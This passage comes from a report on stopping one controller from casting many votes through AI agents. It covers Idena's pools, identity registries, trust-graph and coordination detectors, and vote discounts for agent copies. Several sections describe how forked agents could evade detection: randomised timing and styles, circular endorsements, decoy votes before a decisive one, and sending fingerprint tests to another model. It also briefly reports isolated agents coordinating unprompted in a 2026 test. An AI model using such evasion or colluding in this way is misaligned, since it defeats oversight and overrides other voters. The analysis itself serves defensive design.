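Renting accounts was harder to stop. As the network grew past 6,000 accounts, batches of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one party held all their keys. Modified versions of Idena's software hid the keys from the people solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about more than 500 people who took part in ceremonies for pay or recruited others to do so. The median reward was $14 per account for about 15 minutes' work, compared with the study's median hourly wages of $2.18 in Russia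 and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator could therefore pay well by local standards and keep most of the reward.

Idena tried warning participants with watermarks on the puzzles, with little effect. In March 2021, it decided to bring the groups into the open. Accounts could now officially join a pool, which needed only one node (a computer that helps run the blockchain) and got only one vote. Members no longer had to give the operator their keys. But the change also made large pools more profitable. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each of which earns *c* from ceremonies and *m* from running the blockchain, and costs *t* in participants' time. If a node costs *n*, the pool's profit rose from

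a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n

because one node now served every account. Large pools soon took over most of the network.

| Accounts | Share of accounts, June 2021 | Share of accounts, May 2022 | Share of rewards, May 2022 | Share of votes, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 62% | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 22% | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts delegated to them and found signs in all of them that the operator still had the members' keys. For example, accounts in the same pool acted simultaneously or in immediate succession, and passed on rewards they had earned before joining. Transfers between pools also revealed shared ownership, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 separate entities. By May 2022, these 23 made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct entities but controlled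 at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. The true concentration may have been higher, because the study did not trace the 84 pools with between 15 and 100 accounts.

The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but it is less clear what members understood. Some may have handed over their keys willingly, as people do when they let a broker manage their investments. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most did not know what they were giving up. Two operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take part, and images from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part. The study also found no advertisements for key-keeping services, no lawsuits and no complaints from members about unpaid money. This is consistent with members knowing little about their accounts, but it could also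 mean that many were satisfied with their pay.

By May 2022, Idena's members feared that the network would collapse. Operators were selling their rewards quickly, which pushed down the token's price, and independent participants were becoming a small minority. Because each pool had only one vote, the independents still held 89% of the votes. They changed the rules so that rewards depend partly on the tokens locked in each account but grow more slowly than the amount locked. Like quadratic voting, this rule still needs an identity check to stop people from splitting their tokens across accounts.

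The limit of one vote per pool worked partly because operators cared more about money than votes. They could have withdrawn their accounts from the pools and regained one vote per account after three ceremonies. Together, the large pools had enough accounts for a majority. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator try this, but the rewards in Idena were small. A network that controlled a large treasury would give operators more reason to try.

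### One person per credential, but not always one will

Idena largely succeeded in tying each account to a different person, but it did not ensure that each person decided what their account did. Ohlhaver and colleagues call the first property *de jure* Sybil resistance and the second *de facto* Sybil resistance, and a vote needs both.

Suppose the assembly has 20 verified people, and one of them controls the credentials of ten others. That person casts 11 of the 20 votes, or 55%, and every ballot has a different, valid tag. If outsiders can join, someone who rents 19 outsiders' credentials gets 20 of 39 votes, as the forking agent did.

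People can also sell their credentials outright. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites offered World ID credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was once $30. An issuer can discourage sales by letting people cancel and replace a credential, because a buyer then risks losing what they paid for. It can also require regular face or iris checks. Neither measure stops renting, since the real person can return for every check and has a reason to keep the arrangement going.

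Renting appeared in Idena after the network made accounts difficult to sell, and Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that other networks should expect the same. One case cannot establish that pattern, but the incentive to rent is clear, especially when credentials earn money. Idena's operators did not have to buy influence, because the accounts' earnings covered their cost. If credentials carried only votes, an attacker would bear the full cost. Renting 19 at $14 each would cost $266, far more than forking an agent but still very little if the assembly controls a large budget.

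At Idena, an outsider's access to someone's key was a warning sign. That sign would be less useful if people routinely let AI agents vote for them, as Buterin has proposed for DAOs, because software acting with someone else's credential would be normal. An observer would have to work out whether the agent follows its owner's instructions or those of someone who pays the owner.

### What an agent can be tied to

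Personhood tests do not work on agents themselves. An agent has no irises to scan, and 20 copies of it can use 20 computers to take a test that everyone must take at the same time. Such a test measures computing power, as Douceur's argument implies. Copies also inherit any password or memory that the original could use to prove who it is.

The assembly therefore has to link each agent to something outside it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity combine its operator, network address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This would help someone decide whether to do business with the agent, but most of these details don't show how many other agents the operator has. The table compares links that could be used to limit votes.

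| Tied to | What the tie shows | How a fork can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A verified human | A person who passed a uniqueness test authorised the agent | It uses a credential that its controller rented or bought |
| A legal person | A named person or company answers for the agent | Its controller sets up another company |
| A staked deposit | Someone locked up money for the agent | Its controller pays another deposit |
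| A hash of model weights | The agent is registered under a particular model file | Its controller alters the file slightly |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip is running a particular program | It runs in another protected area or on another chip |

Tying each agent to a human gives the tightest limit, provided the assembly counts votes per human. If it only checks that every agent has a human behind it, one person can still register 20 agents.

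Tying an AI agent to a legal person also makes someone liable for the harm it causes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every AI system is attached to one or more identified legal persons. The paper points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. For voting, the register would also need to trace who owns each company. Otherwise, a firm with 20 subsidiaries could have 20 votes. The design still needs testing in practice, which the paper lists among its open questions.

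Deposits work like the minimum balances described earlier, so a controller with more money can still get proportionally more votes. The assembly can threaten to confiscate the deposits of anyone who votes through several agents, but before confiscating them it has to prove that the agents share a controller.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Hashing the file that contains them produces a short fingerprint, which is identical for exact copies. But changing one weight slightly gives a different hash, even if the agent behaves as before, so a controller could make 20 such changes and register 20 apparently different models. Counting one vote per hash would also take votes from unrelated people who choose the same popular model, as a limit based on lineage would. The assembly also needs evidence that an agent runs the file whose hash it registered.

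Attested hardware has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed statement of which program is running inside it. The program can also create a signing key that never leaves the protected area, so a copy elsewhere cannot vote under the same identity. But a copy running in another protected area can create its own key and obtain an equally valid statement. Even if the assembly allowed only one vote per chip, a controller could buy or rent more chips.

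The assembly could combine these methods, for example by using a human credential to limit the number of votes and attested hardware to check which model casts them. Standards for this are still immature. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents had been finalized.

### Agent registries in late 2026

A registry entry can establish little about an agent under ERC-8004, the registration standard behind the coordinated reviews described earlier. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) identified each agent by a web domain and a blockchain address. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, makes the identity a token that the owner can sell or give away, and lets an owner register an agent without describing it. The specification states that Sybil attacks remain possible and leaves others to build reputation systems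 that resist them. It provides for checks that use deposits or attested hardware, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry for those checks on the main networks by May 2026.

Agent registrations have grown quickly. On BNB Smart Chain, Xiong and colleagues counted 90,145 by 13 May 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 238,206 around the middle of the year, and *Web3 x AI Agents* counted 324,450 by 1 September. Across 16 blockchains, the September total was 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, gives a much higher running total of 1,172,447. The two totals may cover different dates or blockchains. Neither measures how many separate parties control the agents.

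Most entries do not describe a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found that 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and listed a service. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents. Because the registry does not identify operators, researchers have to infer them. For example, the figures for coordinated reviewers come from tracing which accounts got their first funds from the same source. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the results as candidate campaigns.

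*Web3 x AI Agents* describes two ways registrations become inflated. On BNB Smart Chain, the average address registered 1.2 agents, which suggests people were creating a new address for each agent, perhaps in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit per address would affect only the Avalanche pattern. The paper says proof of personhood and registration fees would fail against that pattern, but this depends on how they work. If the system verifies an address's owner once and then allows unlimited registrations, one person can still have many agents. Neither pattern produces extra votes if the system counts one vote per person. Charging a fee for every agent would also make both patterns more expensive, although Ethereum, which has the highest fees of these blockchains, still averages 4.5 agents per address.

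Honest operators can also end up with several identities. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's own agent, which is on three blockchains and has three identity tokens, three reputation scores and no proof on any blockchain that they belong together. Registries also overlap and count different things. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) listed 104,504 agents across 15 registries in March, including 36,338 on Fetch.ai's AgentVerse and only 14,436 on Moltbook, which had reported 1.5 million registrations. If an assembly gave every entry a vote, its electorate would depend on which registry it used.

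Several projects now try to link agents to the people who authorise them. South et al. (2025) argue in *Position* that systems for proving who delegated authority to an agent should be a priority in governing agents. The company Vouched has built one such system, KYA-OS, which adds identity and delegation to a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Vouched has donated it to the foundation as an open project. Such a system can show who authorised an agent, but it can limit each person's votes only if it also shows when two authorisations came from the same person.

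World's AgentKit comes closer to this. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human backs it. World released a test version in March 2026 and later opened it to individuals. Unchained reports that users need a verified World ID, World's app and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World added tools for banks in October, including agent verification.

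World ID had enrolled more than 3 million people when Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote their paper, and nearly 18 million by March 2026. AgentKit relies on World ID, so it shares its weakness. If someone rents out their World ID, the renter's agent can prove that a unique human backs it, even though that human has no say in what the agent does.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Someone whose iris data is stolen can't change their irises the way they could change a password. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how an attacker with that data might fool an Orb and have the person's credential reissued. World says it normally stores a code derived from the scan instead of the image, but it acknowledges in its technical paper that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb.

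Defenders of personhood credentials answer many privacy concerns with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person vote without revealing their name or linking their votes. In September 2026, World released free software meant to make such proofs easier to use on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). These proofs protect voters' privacy from the assembly and other observers, but voters must still trust the issuer with the evidence collected at enrolment. The proofs can also hide abuse. Ohlhaver and colleagues found Idena's pools by following the public activity of individual accounts, and unlinkable credentials would conceal some of those patterns.

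Every test also excludes some people. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, wherever they download the app. Document checks exclude people without papers, and timed picture puzzles are difficult for people with poor eyesight or unreliable internet connections. Accepting several kinds of evidence would let more people vote.

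Using several issuers also reduces the power of any one of them. A sole issuer can keep its opponents out or invent voters, and zero-knowledge proofs make invented voters hard to spot. But if credentials from different issuers cannot be linked, a person who enrols with three issuers can vote three times. The assembly can require each voter to present credentials from k of the m issuers and refuse to accept any credential twice. One person can then cast at most

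⌊m/k⌋ votes

that is, m/k rounded down. With three issuers and two credentials per vote, everyone gets one vote, and no issuer can invent a voter alone. A dishonest issuer can still help a real person cheat, however. It can give that person a second credential, which they combine with the one left over from the honest issuers to cast another vote. Requiring all three credentials prevents this, but then any issuer can exclude anyone.

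Strict uniqueness may not be worth these drawbacks. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite Buterin's view that getting a second identity should be much harder than getting the first, but that making it impossible could be harmful. If a person can have only one identity, it is a valuable target for theft and coercion, and losing it would shut them out entirely.

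## Detecting coordinated or duplicated agents from their behaviour

Identity checks can miss an operator who directs many people's accounts, but the accounts' behaviour can reveal that operator, as it did at Idena. An assembly can look for such signs in records of whom its members deal with, when they act and what they write.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Trust graph | Links between participants, such as friendships, endorsements or paid tasks, and usually a few participants known to be honest | A trust score for each participant |
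| Coordination traces | Times of activity, votes, shared links and wording | A similarity score for each pair, and groups of similar participants |
| Model fingerprint | Answers to test questions, or ordinary writing | The AI model that an agent probably runs on |

None of these outputs identifies a controller. A low trust score means an agent has few links to trusted members, which is also true of an honest newcomer. Similar behaviour can come from a shared controller, a shared model or a shared opinion.

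### Spreading trust through a graph

An agent can make any number of copies of itself and any number of links among them. Links with honest members are harder to get, because an honest member has to agree to each one. Graph methods therefore assume that only a few links, called attack edges, connect the honest members to the copies.

SybilRank is a well-known example. According to *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015), it relies on a property of short random walks, which move at each step from one participant to a randomly chosen neighbour. If a walk starts at an honest participant and stops early, it is more likely to end at an honest participant than at a false one, after an adjustment for how many links each has. SybilRank calculates these probabilities without simulating the walks:

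1. It divides a fixed amount of trust among a few seeds, participants that the operator already knows to be honest.
2. In each round, every participant passes its trust in equal parts to its neighbours.
3. It stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of participants, as *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes.
4. It divides each participant's trust by its number of links and ranks everyone by the result.

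Suppose the assembly's 19 honest members each have six links to other honest members, and only one link connects the 20 copies to the honest members. The honest members then have 115 link ends in total, one of which leads to the copies. A five-step random walk from a typical honest member crosses to the copies about 4% of the time, although the copies make up 51% of the participants. If every honest member also had a link to a copy, each step would cross with probability 1/7, and 54% of walks would cross within five steps.

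SybilLimit uses random walks to let one participant check another without a central operator. Each of them runs many walks and notes the last link of each walk. In a network with m links, if both collect √m random links, they have at least one in common with probability

1 − (1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and further walks raise this probability. Walks from a false participant mostly stay among the false ones, so they rarely produce a match. For this to work, the honest part of the network also has to be fast-mixing, which means that a walk of roughly log n steps among n participants ends at a practically random place.

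### EigenTrust and AgentRank-UC

Trust can also come from past dealings. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks, gives each computer a single trust value based on its history of uploads. Computers rate those they have downloaded from, and each rating is weighted by the trust value of the computer that gave it. Since trust values depend on one another, the algorithm recalculates them until they settle. In simulations, it greatly reduced the number of fake files on the network.

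Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, adapt this idea to AI agents that hire one another for tasks. Their algorithm, AgentRank-UC, calculates a usage score from how often agents call on each other and a competence score from how well the tasks went. It then multiplies the two scores, each raised to a chosen power. The usage scores x satisfy

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

Here P records what share of each agent's calls goes to each other agent, and v is a baseline that gives everyone some score before any calls. A fraction α of the score follows the calls, and the rest follows the baseline. If S is a clique of colluding agents and v_S is its share of the baseline, its usage score is at most

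α + (1 − α)v_S

The clique gets its share v_S of the baseline part and could get at most α from the rest, even if every call in the system went to its members.

This limit is loose. With α = 0.85, a common choice in web ranking, it allows one agent out of 20 to hold 86% of the usage score and 20 out of 39 to hold 93%. If the baseline treats all identities alike, v_S is the clique's share of identities, so the limit approaches 100% as the clique grows. Copies that call only one another still keep whatever the baseline gives them, so 20 copies in the assembly hold at least 51% of the usage score. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share of the baseline, which would help only as far as the verification can be trusted.

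They also prove that a clique cannot reach 100% of the combined score by exchanging calls, provided its share of competence stays below 100%. That limit is also loose, since it allows the 20 copies 94% of the total if usage and competence count equally and the copies have half the competence score. In a simulation with cliques of five to ten agents, the combined score gave the clique much less weight than usage alone did. But the simulated clique members were mediocre, and slightly slower and riskier than average, whereas forks of an excellent agent would all be excellent. Callers also report how well each task went, so a clique can invent successes. The design tries to deter this by auditing 1–5% of reporting relationships in each period.

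### Tests of the graph assumption

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four graph methods, including SybilLimit. The methods calculate different things, but all four rank participants in the trusted seed's community highest, where a community is a group with many links inside it and few to the outside.

To see how much this matters, they measured how often each method ranked a random honest participant above a random false one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. They started with a network of 512 honest participants and gradually rearranged its links, without changing their number, until it formed two communities of 256. At each stage they attached 256 false participants through 40 links. As the two communities separated, every method's score fell close to 0.5, because a seed in one community was about as poorly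 connected to the honest participants in the other as to the false participants.

Eight real networks, including email, Facebook and co-authorship networks, showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and the strength of community structure. An attacker who knows the network can reduce accuracy further. Viswanath and colleagues let the attacker place the same number of links closer to the trusted seed on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, and the methods began to rank false participants above honest ones.

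Placing a seed in every community would help with the first problem, and SybilRank can use several seeds. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, consider this promising but warn that a seed close to the false region may pass much of its trust to that region. They conclude that both assumptions, few attack edges and fast mixing, are "at best dubious" for real social networks. SybilLimit also needs a preparatory step that removes participants with few links. In a network of Wikipedia editors, this step removed more than 85% of the editors, which would be far too many to remove from an electoral roll.

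Evidence from actual attacks was mixed. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, SybilRank found large clusters of fake accounts with few links to real users. On Renren, a Chinese network, researchers found that fakes were mostly isolated from one another and each had many links to real users. Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on a Facebook network and tested five methods. All five did worse than guessing, ranking a random honest user above a random fake 34% to 49% of the time.

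Much simpler checks had worked on Renren. Its fakes sent friend requests to strangers, who often refused them and rarely knew one another. A rule that flagged accounts with fewer than half their requests accepted and almost no friendships among their friends caught more than 98% of fakes and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of real users. Fakes can defeat both checks by befriending one another, but this makes them more likely to form the dense clusters that graph methods can find. Alvisi and colleagues calculate that if real users accept one request in ten, a fake needs at least seven links to other fakes for each link to a real user. This is a good reason to combine methods, although all these figures come from networks of human users and fairly crude fakes.

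A forked agent may have no trouble getting honest links. If it does useful work cheaply, honest agents will hire its copies too, and each job adds a link. New agents also lack the old friendships on which these methods relied. For this reason, Kroehl (2026), in *Sybil-Resistance Methodology Note*, rules out SybilLimit for agents and describes a different check used by MolTrust, a registry that scores agents from 0 to 100. It compares the sets of endorsers of every two agents:

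overlap = endorsers they share / all endorsers of either

If the overlap exceeds 0.8, an agent loses points equal to 10 × overlap × number of endorsers. Two agents with the same four endorsers would lose 40 points each.

If the assembly's 20 copies all endorsed one another, any two would share 18 out of 20 endorsers, an overlap of 0.9, and the penalty would wipe out their scores. But the copies could arrange their endorsements in a circle, with each copy endorsed only by the next four. Neighbours would then share three out of five endorsers, an overlap of 0.6, which is too low to trigger the penalty. Two honest newcomers with the same three endorsers would lose 30 points each. MolTrust has other defences, such as requiring endorsements from at least three fields of activity, but in April 2026 it had only 54 agents and 57 endorsements, and Kroehl acknowledges that nobody had tested it against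 a deliberate attack.

### Traces of coordination

Platforms that look for coordinated campaigns usually compare accounts, because a single post or vote rarely looks suspicious. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) summarises the techniques. Software lists what each account reposted, linked to or tagged, or records the order and timing of its actions. It can also convert an account's writing into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then measures how similar each pair of accounts is, connects the pairs above some threshold and looks for groups.

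Many of these techniques give more weight to rare actions than to common ones, because independent members often take the same common action by chance. Suppose two members vote independently on yes-or-no questions, and each is on the winning side 90% of the time. They agree in 82% of votes (0.9² + 0.1²), so frequent agreement is weak evidence of coordination. But they lose together in only 1% of votes, while two identical copies with the same record would lose together in 10%. Frequent shared losses would still not prove common control, since two honest members of the same political minority would also tend to lose together.

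A strict threshold misses campaigns that vary their behaviour, while a loose one flags unrelated people who read the same news. Berriaud and colleagues would rather reduce the influence of similar posts gradually than decide which accounts are fake.

Language models have made wording a less reliable clue. Berriaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and Menczer in which the best available text classifiers could not tell a bot network's language-model posts from human ones. Timing can still help, as it did with the four Moltbook accounts that Li linked. But a delay is even easier to randomise than a writing style, so an operator who expects this check can avoid it with almost no effort.

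### Fingerprints of the underlying model

The assembly can test whether agents share a model by asking them all the same questions, choosing ones with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a random number or a name for a fictional character. Models tend to give some answers more often than others. If each question has ten equally acceptable answers, two agents that chose among them at random would match on about two questions out of 20. A pair that matched on 15 would probably share a model, or at least much of their training. The assembly can also compare the answers with those of known models. A developer can make a model easier to recognise by training it to give an unusual reply to a secret question.

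An agent's operator can interfere with all of this. Instructions and further training change a model's answers, and an agent can send test questions to one model while using another to decide its votes. To prevent that, the examiner would have to hide the test among ordinary tasks or rely on attested hardware.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only which model an agent is built on, not who controls it. Suppose 3,000 agents run on the same popular model, and one party controls 20 of them. The fingerprint would correctly identify all 3,000, but fewer than 1% of them would belong to that party. Fingerprinting is useful for finding agents that may share a blind spot, and it can supplement other evidence of common control.

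### Agreement between copies and between independent judges

Better software can reduce some of these errors, but Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that one of them is unavoidable if the software sees only what the agents report. Suppose a question has two answers, yes and no, which are equally likely to be right. Two agents are each right with probability p, and both say yes. If the second agent merely copied the first, the chance that yes is right is p. If the agents judged independently, it is

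p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.7, the chance is 0.700 for a copy and 0.845 for an independent judgement. The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.072 in either case. Choosing an answer at random does not reduce the average error in the worse case.

The gap between independent and copied agreement widens with more agents. If 20 agents, each with 70% accuracy, all say yes after judging independently, the odds that they are right are about 23 million to one. If 19 of them are copies of the remaining agent, the chance that they are right is still 70%, because the copies add no evidence.

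Similarity still has some use despite the theorem, as Bara points out. An assembly that knew how common copying was could at least be right on average, but it would have to learn this from another source, such as records of where each agent got its information. If half of all pairs were copies, for instance, the right figure for a pair that said yes would be 0.753. The theorem also concerns only accuracy, not fairness between controllers, since two agents can copy the same report while acting for different people.

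Bara also ran an experiment on software that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations and uses the number of groups as an estimate of how many separate sources there are. A small language model read short memos about fictional companies, estimated each company's revenue and explained its estimates. For each of 200 companies, Bara compared four reports based on the same memo with four reports based on separate memos. Bara also replaced the model's explanations with standard texts in either similar or different styles, which varied the wording without changing the estimates.

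Changing from similar to different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The software could wrongly merge similarly worded reports from different memos or wrongly split differently worded reports from the same memo. Bara tried every possible similarity threshold, and at least one of these two error rates was always 84.6% or higher.

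These figures describe a deliberately hard case. The program that supplied the new explanations never read the old ones, so the wording held practically no information that any software could use to tell which memo lay behind it. The experiment shows how badly software that groups reports by similarity can fail when someone else controls the wording, as the controller of a group of forks does. It used one small model, one task and one way of grouping reports, so it doesn't establish how often similarity misleads in ordinary use.

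### False accusations

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents in an electorate are false, and a detector flags 95% of the false agents and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 95 false agents and 198 honest ones.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 198 |

Two thirds of the flagged agents are honest, so removing everyone on the list would disenfranchise 198 honest members to get rid of 95 false ones. Even the simple checks from Renren, with 98% detection and 0.5% false alarms, would flag about 50 honest agents along with 98 false ones. If 20% of the electorate were false, the first detector would do much better, with 1,900 correct flags and 160 wrong ones. The assembly usually doesn't know the true share of false agents, and it can't infer it from the number of flags alone.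 In the first example, the detector flags 2.9% of the electorate, almost three times the share that is false.

A second test can help separate false agents from honest ones. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, running it on the 293 flagged agents would leave about 90 false agents and four honest ones. But tests of timing and wording may make related errors, because an honest agent's model can affect both its timing and its wording.

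Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so comparing every pair produces about 50 wrong links even if the false match rate is only one in a million. Each wrong link can join two unrelated groups.

An attacker can also frame honest agents. Suppose a registry penalises agents that share endorsers and accepts unsolicited endorsements. An attacker with 20 accounts could endorse both a fake agent and an honest rival that has two genuine endorsers. The two agents would then share 20 of their 22 combined endorsers, an overlap of 0.91, and the rival would lose its whole score under MolTrust's formula. An attacker could similarly mislead other detectors by imitating a rival's wording and voting times.

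Treating a flag as a reason to investigate is safer than treating it as proof. The assembly could ask a flagged agent's operator for more evidence and let the agent's vote stand in the meantime, unless the disputed votes would decide the result. Viswanath and colleagues note that people have legitimate reasons for holding several accounts, such as keeping work and private life apart, and suggest designing systems so that extra accounts bring no extra privileges.

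### Similar agents with different owners, and different agents with one owner

Older detectors could often treat very similar behaviour as suspicious, because unrelated people rarely write the same sentences or make the same mistakes. Unrelated people's AI agents may do so routinely. If 20 people use the same assistant to vote, their agents may read the agenda at the same scheduled time, give similar reasons and misread the same paragraph. Bara measured part of this effect. When the small model read the same memo repeatedly, its reading errors had a correlation of 0.719 from one run to the next, although no run had access to the others' answers.

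One remedy is to compare agents with others on the same model instead of with the whole electorate. If unrelated agents on a popular model agree in 85% of votes, a pair that agrees in 86% is unremarkable. Votes on which the owners' interests conflict are more informative, since agents that serve different people should vote differently on them. But this requires knowing something about the owners, and in many decisions their interests don't conflict.

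Agents that do coordinate may not have a common controller. In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated during a test without a common instruction to do so. An assembly might still want to limit such a group's influence, but it would be wrong to treat the agents' owners as one person.

Detection can also miss agents that do share a controller. A person running 20 accounts by hand has to maintain 20 writing styles and daily routines, and usually slips up. Someone controlling AI agents can use a short instruction to give each fork its own personality, schedule and circle of contacts, or run the forks on different models to defeat fingerprinting.

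Copies must vote the same way to be useful to their controller, but perhaps only once. A controller who cares about a single large grant can first have 20 agents vote at random on 50 minor motions. Their records would look as independent as anyone's until they all voted for the grant.

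## Discounting votes that share an ancestor

Agents can hide a common controller by varying their behaviour, but sometimes the assembly knows that several agents have a common origin because a member declared its forks or a registry recorded their lineage. It then has to decide how much their votes should count together. If each of 20 copies gets a full vote, they have a majority, but if all 20 share one vote, the assembly ignores anything they noticed separately. A compromise is a shared-ancestor discount, which reduces the combined weight of agents that descend from the same source. A statistical formula can set the discount if the votes are judgements on a question with a right answer.

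### The effective number of votes

Suppose the assembly wants to estimate the cost of a project, and m copies of an agent each report a figure. Two errors separate each report from the truth. All the copies make one of them, perhaps because they learned the same false fact in training, and its variance (its average squared size) is σ². Each copy makes the other on its own, for example by overlooking a line in the budget, and its variance is ν². Averaging the reports shrinks the individual errors, because they partly cancel, but leaves the shared error as it was. The variance of the average is

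σ² + ν²/m

Let ρ be the shared part of a single report's variance:

ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

This is also the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If v stands for σ² + ν², the variance of the average becomes

v × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]/m

The average of n independent reports would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the m correlated ones:

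n = m/[1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The formula comes from survey research. In 1965, the statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much precision a survey loses when its respondents are sampled in clusters of similar people. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, known as the design effect, as roughly 1 + ρ(B − 1) for clusters of B observations. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for yes-or-no votes. Bara shows that the formula gives exactly the right discount if errors follow a normal distribution and the copies are equally accurate and equally correlated. Otherwise it is an approximation.

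The table applies it to the assembly, in which 19 independent members face 20 copies.

| ρ | Effective votes of 20 copies | Their share of all weight | Largest possible share, with any number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 51.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 26.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

As the number of copies grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 a million copies count as no more than two votes. This limits dilution, because the family's share of the assembly can't exceed 1/(1 + 19ρ).

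With ρ = 0.5, each of the 20 copies gets about 0.095 of a vote. If 12 vote for a motion and 8 vote against it, they add 1.14 votes for and 0.76 against. The discount can restore the accuracy that the assembly loses when identical copies outvote everyone else.

### Estimating ρ

To estimate ρ, the assembly needs past questions with known answers. It records where each agent was wrong and calculates how strongly the records of each pair correlate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine language models that judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine were worth

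9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes

The calculation has to use the correlation between members' errors, not between their votes. Suppose two members judge independently, each is right 90% of the time, and half the questions have "yes" as the right answer. Their errors are uncorrelated, but their votes have a correlation of 0.64 because both are usually right. An assembly that put 0.64 into the formula would count 20 independent experts as 1.5 votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the design effect separately for items with different true answers. Without that step, two of its models appeared to have much higher correlations than the rest.

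Copies don't have to communicate to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that if copies of a model answer separately, ρ depends only on how the model's chance of being right varies between questions:

ρ = variance of that chance / [p(1 − p)]

where p is its average. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, ρ is 0, and many copies together will nearly always find the answer. If it is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1, and extra copies add nothing.

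Real models are closer to the second case. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 depending on the model and the test. Averaged over the tests, 30 copies of a model were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 votes. The models were small, and most had to answer before giving their reasons. Two that reasoned first had a lower average ρ, 0.66 against 0.81, so today's larger reasoning models may have a lower ρ than most of those tested. Even so, the value of 0.5 used for the assembly is probably too low, which would give the copies too much weight.

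### Weights from a family tree

The formula treats all relatives alike, but two agents that forked last week probably share more errors than two that forked a year ago. The assembly can allow for this with a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair's errors vary together. The best weights minimise the variance of the weighted average and are proportional to V⁻¹**1**, where V is the matrix and **1** is a column of ones.

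If all agents are equally accurate, the assembly can use correlations in place of covariances. It then needs weights such that each agent's own weight, plus the sum of every other agent's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two, equals 1. The sum of the weights is the effective number of votes.

Take two recent forks, A and B, and a distant cousin, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
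| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
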